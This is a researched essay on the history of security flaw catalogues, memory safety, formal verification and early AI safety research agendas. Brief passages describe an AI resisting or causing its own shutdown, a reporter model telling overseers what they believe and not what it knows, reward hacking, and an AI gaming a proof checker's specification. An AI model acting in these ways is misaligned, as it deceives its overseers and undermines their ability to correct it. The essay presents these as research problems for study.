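Critics called this approach "penetrate and patch," and in the 1970s the criticism was largely fair. A failed break-in might mean only that the team lacked imagination. Each new team usually found different kinds of flaws, so nobody could tell how many remained. Secrecy also kept customers from learning from each other's mistakes.

Two projects tried to learn more from the break-ins by looking for what the flaws had in common. The RISOS project, led by Robert Abbott, sorted operating-system flaws into seven classes in 1976. In one class, incomplete parameter validation, the system accepts an instruction from a user's program without checking all of it, so a user might get the system to store a result at an address that belongs to someone else. In another, the system checks a request properly but the user changes it before the system acts. In 1978, the Protection Analysis project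 at the University of Southern California grouped the flaws it had collected into four broad categories, which its researchers hoped to turn into patterns that a program could search for.

A class of flaws can suggest a remedy that a single flaw doesn't. The first Multics machine checked users' instructions in software, and the team that broke into it found a mistake in that check. The next machine made the check automatically in hardware, which prevented a whole family of errors rather than just the one the team had found.

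In 1994, Carl Landwehr and three colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory published *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, which documented 50 flaws and classified each by how it arose (by accident or on purpose), when it entered the system, and where it was. This separated questions that earlier lists had mixed together. A flaw that programmers introduce during maintenance calls for a different response from one that was in the original design. But the 50 cases came from whatever people had written up, so they could not show how common each type was.

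In 1999, MITRE, which had built the first demonstration security kernel, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Until then, companies had used different names for the same flaw, so their lists could not be combined. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue of types of mistake rather than individual cases, followed in 2006. By 2024, CVE was growing by about 40,000 entries a year.

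A rising count of known flaws doesn't necessarily mean that software is getting worse, since there is more software and more people are looking for flaws, but it is hardly a sign of success either. If the catalogues had led only to 40,000 separate repairs a year, critics would be right to call the work endless patching.

### Memory safety

The best evidence against that charge comes from memory safety. A program is memory-safe if it can use only the memory it is supposed to. In the C language, a programmer can set aside room for 16 characters and then accept 40 from a user. In this error, called a buffer overflow, the extra 24 characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take control of the program. In a related error, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, when something else may be stored there.

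When companies classified their flaws by type, memory-safety errors stood out. Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported in 2019 that these errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year, and that the share had been roughly constant for more than a decade. Engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, also found that around 70% of 912 serious bugs dating from 2015 onward were memory-safety errors.

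These shares could have reflected what researchers were good at finding (the streetlight effect again), since automated tools detect memory errors more easily than, say, a missing permission check. But attackers also relied on memory errors, which made up 39 (67%) of the 58 previously unknown flaws that Google's Project Zero team recorded in real attacks in 2021.

The result depends on which software people count. Microsoft and Google had large amounts of code in C and its successor C++. Across all CVE records, which include many websites, the top type of flaw in the 2024 CWE ranking was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

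Both the problem and a remedy were known before the catalogues. Karger and Schell wrote in *Thirty Years Later* that a programmer using PL/I, the language of Multics, would have had to work very hard to create a buffer overflow. The catalogues showed that one kind of mistake accounted for most of the serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software, and that decades of fixing them one at a time had barely changed the proportion. This gave companies a reason to pay for something as disruptive as a new programming language.

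Many of them chose Rust, a language that came from deep work on this one problem. Its compiler tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects most code that could misuse it. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in marked sections, which they have to examine by hand. *RustBelt*, a 2018 paper by Ralf Jung and colleagues, gives a machine-checked proof that a realistic core of the language is safe.

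Google's Android team began writing much of its new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share was not simply the result of an increase in other flaws.

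The team achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code because people gradually find and fix those in unchanged code. Vander Stoep and Rebert calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Patching is therefore better at reducing the number of flaws than the Anderson panel believed, but the panel was right that it can't keep out an attacker who needs only one flaw.

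Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities by November 2025. The Android team had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if they had missed 99 out of every 100, the rate would be only 20 per million.

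Android's engineers also undid changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. The A1 requirements had made secure software slower and more expensive to produce, whereas Rust seems to have made Android's development faster. Customers didn't have to pay extra or accept new restrictions, so Rust didn't face the market resistance that ended the VAX kernel.

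Ideas from the old kernel projects also proved useful here. PSOS had relied on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that give a program specific rights to specific objects. In 2010, Neumann and Watson announced in *Capabilities Revisited* that SRI and the University of Cambridge would build a new system based on capabilities. The work became CHERI, a processor design in which each reference to memory carries its own limits, so the hardware can stop a buffer overflow even in an old C program. This line of research had looked dead in 1980, but it suited a problem that flaw counts later showed to be urgent.

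Memory safety is a success for both strategies. Cataloguing flaws showed that memory errors were worth years of concentrated work, and that work reduced them in ways that patching alone had not. The kernel builders chose a good target for the military computers of 1972, but they had no running count of real flaws from which to see when it stopped being the main problem. Counting also has limits, since fixing one kind of flaw leaves others. Rust does nothing about a program that correctly follows a bad rule about who may see a file, and most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are not memory errors.

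### Why neither side could prove its case

The dispute between Lipner and the kernel builders lasted so long partly because claims about security are hard to test. Cormac Herley pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that one break-in shows a system is insecure, but no number of failed attempts shows it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a protection is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. Karger and Schell's claim that it was essential to rebuild systems around a security kernel is of this kind. It may be true, but a product that has no such kernel and has never been broken into is not evidence against it.

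Herley and Paul van Oorschot (2017) applied similar reasoning to proofs in *SoK: Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. A proof gives certainty about a mathematical model, but only observation can show whether a real machine behaves like the model. They argue that security researchers often blur these two questions. In 1979, Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel's design was "penetration-proof" as long as it precisely followed the model. In 2018, researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets by measuring small differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. People who wrote proofs about software had generally assumed that such timing did not matter, although security researchers had known about covert timing channels since the 1970s.

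Herley and van Oorschot want researchers to make claims that observations could contradict. "Code written in this language will contain far fewer memory errors" meets that standard, unlike "this system is secure." If Android's Rust code had produced memory errors at the old rate, the team would have seen it in its own records within a few years. Anderson's panel had no comparable test for the last row of its table.

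## How did formal verification get from a few proved programs to wider use?

Researchers kept working on program proof after the market for secure kernels collapsed, and some eventually verified entire programs that people now use. Others made proof useful sooner by proving less about each program.

### What a program proof is

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs someone tries, while a proof covers every input. The usual way of writing such proofs comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. Each statement about a program has three parts, as in his example of dividing x by y using only subtraction:

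| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition before | x and y are whole numbers, zero or greater |
| Code | Set r to x and q to 0. While r is at least y, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. |
| Condition after | x = r + y × q, and r is less than y |

To divide 17 by 5, the program reduces r from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. At every stage, r + 5q is 17. The proof shows that this works for any x and y. The equation x = r + y × q holds at the start, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the total doesn't change. The loop stops only when r is less than y, which is the other half of the final condition.

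Hoare needed 12 numbered steps to write the proof. He also warned that his rules don't show that a program ever finishes. This program doesn't finish if y is 0, because subtracting 0 never makes r smaller. The proof is still correct, since it covers only runs that end.

### The case against proof

Hoare hoped engineers would one day prove the correctness of the program, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, and the hardware. Their confidence in the results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics." He admitted this would take much more powerful techniques, but thought the rising cost of errors would eventually justify the effort.

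De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification was bound to fail. They pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes, find simpler versions and use the result in their own work, rather than by checking formal steps. The proof of a program is long, tedious and useless to anyone else, so nobody will read it and people can accept it only on faith.

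They also doubted that researchers could extend verification from textbook algorithms to working software. An algorithm has a short specification that may last for centuries, but the specification of a real system was often about as long as the system itself and could change daily. The payroll of the French national railroad, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing a single line of a program might mean starting the proof again. Nobody had yet verified a working system, and they predicted that an automatic verifier, if someone built one, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

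People still disagree about the paper. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a collection of 46 classic computer science papers would include it, although a colleague of the editor had complained of its "polemical overreach."

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that the disasters he and others had feared had mostly not happened. Software errors accounted for only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably linked to dependence on computers. He credited this reliability to careful reviews, systematic testing, the repair of errors in products already in use, and over-engineering. Some telephone systems, for example, ran extra programs that looked for suspicious records and reset them, which could lengthen the time between crashes from hours to months.

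Hoare thought that repairing errors worked because people use software in very predictable ways. Once programmers have fixed the errors on the usual paths, a typical remaining error might occur only once every 5,000 years. If users still report a hundred new errors a year, the program must contain about half a million. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them, and customers would hardly notice.

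This explains why software became reliable, but it gives no reason to expect software to be secure. Ordinary customers rarely encounter those half a million errors, but an attacker looks for them. Proof is therefore most useful where someone is trying to make a system fail, or where a failure is too rare for tests to find and too harmful to allow. Hoare advised proof researchers to concentrate on the most critical parts of large systems, such as code that coordinates simultaneous tasks or recovers from a partial breakdown. He also pointed out that their work had already improved ordinary programming by showing why some ways of structuring a program make it easier to reason about.

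### Proving less about more systems

One way to make proof practical was to drop the goal of complete correctness and check a single rule automatically. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking. A model checker searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks the rule.

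Suppose two programs share a printer, and each can be idle, waiting or printing. Together they have nine possible states. The checker starts with both idle, follows every possible next step, and reports any sequence of steps that ends with both printing. Nobody has to write a proof, and the engineer can see exactly how the error happens. But the number of states grows very fast as programs are added, and twenty such programs have about 3.5 billion. Researchers spent much of the following decades finding ways to check huge groups of states at once.

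Hardware designers had good reason to adopt these methods because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it gave 1.33374 when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, but the correct answer is about 1.33382. The chip used a table for division that was missing five entries, and the error cost Intel about $475 million. Intel then greatly expanded its use of formal verification, and rival AMD had J Moore and colleagues prove that the division routine in its new processor was correct. Arithmetic suits proof because everyone agrees on the right answer, so the specification is short and unlikely to change.

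Microsoft used a similar approach for device drivers, the programs that let Windows control printers, disks and other equipment. Outside companies write many of them, and a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, Microsoft researchers began building a tool called SLAM to check whether drivers follow the rules for interacting with Windows. For example, if a driver takes a lock, which keeps other programs away from shared data, it must release the lock before taking it again.

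SLAM first reduces the driver to a much simpler program that keeps only a few yes-or-no facts. Suppose a driver takes a lock if n is greater than 0, does some work, and then releases the lock if n is greater than 0. A simplified version that ignores n seems to allow the driver to take the lock and never release it. SLAM checks whether the real driver could follow that path and finds that it couldn't. It then adds the fact "n is greater than 0" to the simplified version and tries again, and the false alarm disappears. Byron Cook of Amazon, interviewed in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes this technique as fully automatic and good at proving that programs use an interface correctly.

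A driver that passes the checks may still have other faults, such as printing the wrong page. But because the checks are automatic and the rules are the same for every driver, Microsoft could give the tool to developers who knew nothing about proof. Facebook later did something similar with Infer, which checks the code in every update to the company's mobile apps, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*.

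### Proving one program completely

Other researchers kept the original goal of full correctness but applied it to very small programs. An Australian team chose seL4, a microkernel, which is the minimal core of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues chose a compiler, CompCert. Both teams used proof assistants, programs that help a person build a proof and then check every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle, and Leroy's team used Coq.

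| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C, with 7,500 verified | About 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries | About 32,000 lines of Coq |
| Total effort | About 25 person-years | About 3 person-years |

The seL4 totals come from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, and the CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. CompCert needed less effort partly because Leroy's team wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, so they could reason about it directly. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines of Coq and had taken six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

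The seL4 proof shows that the C code can do only what a much simpler, abstract description of the kernel allows. It rules out crashes, endless loops inside the kernel and buffer overflows, as long as the hardware and the unverified parts, including the code that starts the machine, work correctly. Before the team began proving the C code in earnest, people using the kernel and adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs, and showed that the kernel enforces its rules on who may access what.

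CompCert addresses a different problem, which is that a faulty compiler can turn a C program that has been proved correct into incorrect machine code. CompCert translates the program in 14 steps, and Leroy's team proved that each one preserves the program's behavior. For some of the code, they only had to prove a checker for its output. For example, one step decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. Unproved code finds an arrangement, then a small proved checker confirms that no two values needed at the same time share a slot. If the check fails, CompCert stops instead of producing bad code.

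Independent tests suggest that CompCert's proof worked as intended. Researchers generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. The seL4 project's website quotes their finding that, as of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which they had found no translation errors, after about six years of processor time. An earlier version had made a wrong assumption about the unproved part that reads in the C code, and the developers corrected it.

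Besides safety, the proof offered customers faster software. Companies that wrote safety-critical software often switched off a compiler's optimizations because they didn't trust them. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is infrastructure*, report that CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of its software by 12%.

These two projects refuted the prediction that nobody would verify a real program. They also weakened the objection that nobody would read the proofs. A small program checks every step, and the many people who rely on it for different proofs have reason to look for flaws in it. Their scrutiny is fairly close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought program proof could never have.

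Their warning about change was partly right. Adding one simple function to seL4 took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. But another change, which affected under 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the proof, and re-verification took about a person-year.

### The helicopter test

Neither proof showed that a whole vehicle or network could resist attack. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* proposed using the small verified kernel to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code, without proving every line. The American defense research agency DARPA tried a similar approach from 2011 to 2016 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS).

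*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the DARPA program began. DARPA gave a Red Team of professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles, including their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. In one attack, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft.

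The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, ten times as many as seL4 has. They did not prove all of it fully correct. They wrote much of it in a new language designed to produce only memory-safe code, and proved a few properties of the whole system. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it.

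After 16 months, the Red Team got another six weeks, again with the source code and all the design documents. It failed to break in, which is more informative than most such failures because it had succeeded in the same exercise before the changes. But DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked. An attacker could still jam the radio, and the new quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between set points.

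The researchers applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, describes the final test in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The team used seL4 to separate the camera software from the flight controls, and let the Red Team put any code they liked on the camera's side. The Red Team then tried to disrupt the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. They repeatedly crashed the camera software, which the system restarted, but couldn't affect anything else. The pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary helicopter.

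HACMS combined the two approaches. The team proved a few narrow properties across a large amount of code, and relied on a complete proof only for the small component that isolated the others from one another.

### What made depth pay

Each proved line of code brought more benefit than before, but proving it was not much faster. The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of code, excluding work on tools. That is roughly three lines per working day, much the same pace as decades earlier.

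The choice of what to verify best explains how formal verification spread. A microkernel has very little code, but every other program on the machine depends on it, and it can limit the damage when one of them fails. The seL4 team left nearly everything else out of their microkernel, so they could prove its code correct, whereas the builders of the much larger VAX kernel had planned to prove only its design.

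The project put another nine person-years into languages, libraries and automation that later projects could use. The team estimated that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take six person-years instead of 20. Verification also benefited from faster solvers for a standard puzzle, which is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values makes a long formula true. Many questions about programs reduce to this puzzle. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran old and new solvers on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 of the test problems, while the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds.

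Finally, a machine could check the results. Researchers who spend years on one problem can easily persuade themselves that they are succeeding. A proof assistant doesn't count a step as proved until its proof is complete, so the seL4 team always knew how much was left to prove. Researchers in most fields can't measure their progress that precisely. But the checker could confirm only that the team had proved their specification, and they needed a test like DARPA's to find out whether it was worth proving.

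### Proof as routine work at Amazon

Amazon's engineers turned to formal methods because testing couldn't cover the enormous number of states their systems can reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite an error in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. One-in-a-million events happen every second in a system of that size.

Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that his group chooses what to prove by asking what worries customers and which parts the company's engineers find hard to get right. This guards against the streetlight effect, because people who know nothing about proof help pick the targets.

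At Amazon, one verification project led to the next. Customers write policies that determine who may use their data, and many weren't sure they had written them correctly. Amazon gave them tools to check, which required defining exactly what each policy meant. Customers then asked how they could know that Amazon interpreted the policies the same way, so the company proved that its policy interpreter, which runs over a billion times a second, matches the definition it had already written.

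The effort needed to verify software varies greatly. Amazon's tools automatically prove the procedure that sets up secure internet connections, because the code is simple. For a new system that separates customers' programs on shared machines, the company needed about one proof expert for every engineer, which few organizations can afford. Brookings notes that the most advanced methods are still far from routine use by ordinary developers, who lack training, suitable tools and agreement on which method to use when.

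### A British program changes its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to use AI to make such proofs affordable. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program started in 2024 with the more specific goal of developing a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI. People would describe a system, such as an electricity grid, mathematically and specify what must not happen to it. An AI would then propose how to run the grid, and the gatekeeper would let the AI act only if its plan was proved to meet the specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade other countries to require something similar.

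ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning that this required. In November 2025, it canceled that part of the program shortly before applications closed. The program's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have found any application worth funding.

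*Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, by then the program's director, also gives a political reason for the change. She writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The new plan measures progress on two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify, from ordinary software to machines that involve physics, chance and neural networks. Scale is how close the verified product is to real use, from a toy example to software that survives regular updates and attacks. A proof about a simplified power grid would widen scope without adding much scale, while a verified firewall in daily use would do the opposite.

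The program's approach is still narrow, since everything in it depends on proof, but its possible applications are now much broader. It has also picked an easier place to start, cybersecurity, where feedback comes quickly and AI is making attacks more dangerous. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security components in eight-week sprints, with a separate team trying to break each one, much as DARPA did.

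Both stated reasons for the change were events outside the program, not findings that the gatekeeper couldn't work. A depth-first plan can fail just because circumstances change faster than the work progresses, as the builders of the VAX kernel learned after nearly a decade. ARIA lost far less because it had divided the funding into phases. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, but hadn't yet awarded the £18 million. The toolkit is also less risky than the canceled research, since it should become more useful as other people's AI improves.

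### Cheaper proofs and the right specification

AI suits this work because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. An AI can make any number of mistakes while searching, as long as a small trusted program checks the result. CompCert likewise uses unproved code to search for storage slots and then checks the result. Cook reports that generative AI is already very good at helping to find proofs.

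Writing the abstract specification for seL4 took about four person-months, and the proof took 11 person-years. If an AI could write the whole proof, most of the labor would disappear. It is less clear how much AI has reduced the work of verifying complete systems in practice. In May 2026, Ammann described the savings as something AI tools stood to deliver, and ARIA treated practical verification at scale as a hypothesis to test in one of its calls for proposals.

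Even if proofs became easy to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy his definition of a verified compiler, because it would never produce wrong code. Hoare's division program meets its specification when the divisor is 0 by running forever. A human engineer would notice either problem at once, but an AI that searches for anything the checker will accept might not. ARIA argues correctly that proofs are harder to cheat than tests because they have to cover every case, but those are only the cases and requirements that somebody thought to write down.

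De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that no formal method can prove that a written specification matches the informal idea people start with. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. Part of the program therefore funds ways to help people examine these, for example by showing surprising cases that a specification would allow.

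Verification becomes harder as its scope widens. The HACMS team could state precisely which messages a quadcopter should ignore. Verifying an AI that manages a power grid would also require a trustworthy model of the grid and its surroundings. One form of specification in the new thesis limits the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and the people who would bear that risk may disagree.

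## What did the early AI safety agendas choose, and what became of them?

The first people to write research agendas for AI safety were worried about systems that nobody had built or formally specified, and they disagreed about how closely those systems would resemble existing ones. Between 2014 and 2022, some committed to a few questions that they expected to matter whatever engineers built. Others drew up long lists, and one influential group picked five problems.

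### Theory before machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, pursued the boldest depth-first agenda. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to a MIRI strategy update (2024), one founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

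Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out six topics for MIRI to work on.

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should a system learn about a world that it is part of? |
| Decision theory | What would an ideal procedure for making decisions look like? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a system reason about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't had time to work out? |
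| Vingean reflection | How can anyone reason reliably about an agent more intelligent than they are? |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a system that is able to resist correction? |
| Value specification | How can a system learn what people value? |

They looked for topics where researchers could make progress immediately, where few people were working, and where the results would help with alignment specifically. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community. They also wanted topics that people couldn't safely leave to future AI, such as safeguards against deception, because a system with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a bad choice to design them.

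One of their smaller problems concerns a shutdown button. The designer wants a system that shuts down when someone presses the button and has no reason to influence whether they press it. However, a system has a reason to prevent the press if it expects to do worse by its own goals as a result, and a reason to cause the press if it expects to do better. One proposed technique adjusts the system's goals so that it is indifferent to whether someone presses the button, but Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

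Soares and Fallenstein argue for starting with theory by analogy with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea lets programmers explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence because they thought testing alone would miss too much. They cite an experiment in which a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

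When MIRI posted the agenda online, one reader objected that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The chess example fits this objection quite well, because Shannon had electronic computers to think about, while Poe had only a fake chess machine with a man inside.

MIRI soon shifted effort away from the agenda. According to its *New paper* (2016), it planned to give about half its time to a second agenda, with eight research areas related to machine learning. In 2017 it changed its main focus again, to a program with much more engineering. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed," meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was referring to the 2017 program, though people sometimes take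 his statement as a verdict on agent foundations. That older research continued on a smaller scale.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public had been more receptive to warnings than they had expected. At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note to the announcement that research was still what the institute did best. Later that year, MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Abram Demski, who lost his job there, reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024).

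The closure is only weak evidence that MIRI had picked the wrong problems, because a lack of time could also explain it. Most MIRI researchers in a 2023 poll expected human-level AI within ten years, so a correct theory that took thirty years would come too late. But MIRI also admitted that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

Opinions of the research differ, and the people giving them are not neutral. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one of its employees called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts in 2023 and 2024, lists overreliance on theoretical argument among the field's mistakes that interviewees mentioned most often. Many of them criticized MIRI, but nobody from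 MIRI was available for an interview.

### One problem and a supply of counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, chose an even narrower target. Its first major report, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, was about a single problem they called eliciting latent knowledge.

ARC imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video would look normal, but the AI might have predicted the theft and represented it in its internal calculations. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" that would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" using the information in those calculations.

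Trainers can only grade answers they can check. One possible reporter answers with what the AI knows, and another with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people understand the situation, so trainers can't tell them apart. The answers differ only when people have been fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most.

ARC worked on this by proposal and counterexample. One researcher suggested a training method, and another described a possible world, however contrived, where it would produce the wrong reporter. The first then repaired the method or gave it up. This was quick because nobody had to run an experiment, and outsiders could join in. ARC offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022 and awarded dozens, but none of the proposals solved the problem. It then turned to the more mathematical question of how to formalize explanations of a neural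 network's behavior, partly hoping to detect when a network gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason.

ARC's problem was precise enough to make it easy to tell when a proposal had failed, which is hard in most of AI safety. But ARC asked for a method that works in the worst case anyone can describe, so it would have rejected a method that fails in some contrived world, even though that method might work on every system people go on to build.

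### Lists of directions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, backed a much wider program. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in a magazine in 2015, covered job losses, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy as well as technical work on AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities, but signing did not commit them to any of the directions. The priorities were also unranked, which gave people little to disagree with.

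Several of these topics soon became fields of their own. By 2021, there was so much work on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics that the next generation of technical agendas could leave those topics out. The four technical areas in the 2015 list were verification, validity, security and control. ARIA's proof program is a recent example of verification.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how existing areas of AI research could help prevent human extinction. They deliberately drew directions from very different parts of the field. For each one, they described a scenario in which it would matter and warned how it could backfire. They grouped the directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. Twelve concern one person (or a group acting as one) and one system, and four concern several of each. The grouping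 draws attention to a risk missing from most other agendas, which is that systems that each obey their owners could still cause a disaster together.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was written for ordinary machine-learning researchers. It sorted its problems into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment, and "systemic safety," which covers the surroundings in which people use AI. It argued that the field needs all four because each protects against some failures that the others miss. For example, an attacker can still take over the computer that runs an aligned system.

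They also rated every problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection received the top rating for importance and tractability. Using machine learning for cybersecurity, where ARIA's program now starts, received the top rating for neglectedness and tractability. But they warned that the ratings apply to one additional researcher. If the whole community followed them, the neglected problems would become crowded, much as Kitcher's chemists all chose the better method.

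The *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts of 2022 revised this list for readers worried about extinction. They argued that the field should diversify its research because AI and the institutions around it form a complex system, in which nobody can reliably predict which research will matter. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and his coauthor considered only problems that researchers could study experimentally without making AI more capable in general. Each entry includes objections to working on that problem. The entry on building AI that can do moral philosophy reports no existing research.

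| Agenda | Number of directions | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 13 short-term directions and 4 long-term areas | None |
| Critch and Krueger | 29 | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 12 problems in 4 areas | One to three points each for importance, neglectedness and tractability |
| *Pragmatic AI Safety*, fifth post | Many of the same areas and a few more | The same three ratings |

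The ratings improve on an unranked list, but they are coarse. All four alignment problems in the 2022 post got the maximum score for both importance and neglectedness, and three of them got identical scores throughout. The ratings would not help a newcomer choose between working on honest AI and working on AI that avoids seeking power.

These lists have lasted mainly as ways to organize the subject. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for instance, uses the same four areas as Hendrycks and colleagues. The lists' influence on what people worked on is harder to determine. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of the directions they listed for reasons unrelated to extinction, so later work on a direction doesn't show that the list prompted it.

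### Five concrete problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took a middle course. They thought debates about superintelligence had become needlessly speculative, and looked for problems that researchers could already study with experiments but that would become more important as AI improved. They illustrated each problem with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Status in 2025–2026 |
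|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Faded as a separate topic |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Very active, with a wider meaning |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it can't ask about every object | Active, with a harder goal |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Faded, except for machines that learn in the physical world |
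| Distributional shift | Use office cleaning methods in a factory, where they are dangerous | Active under other names |

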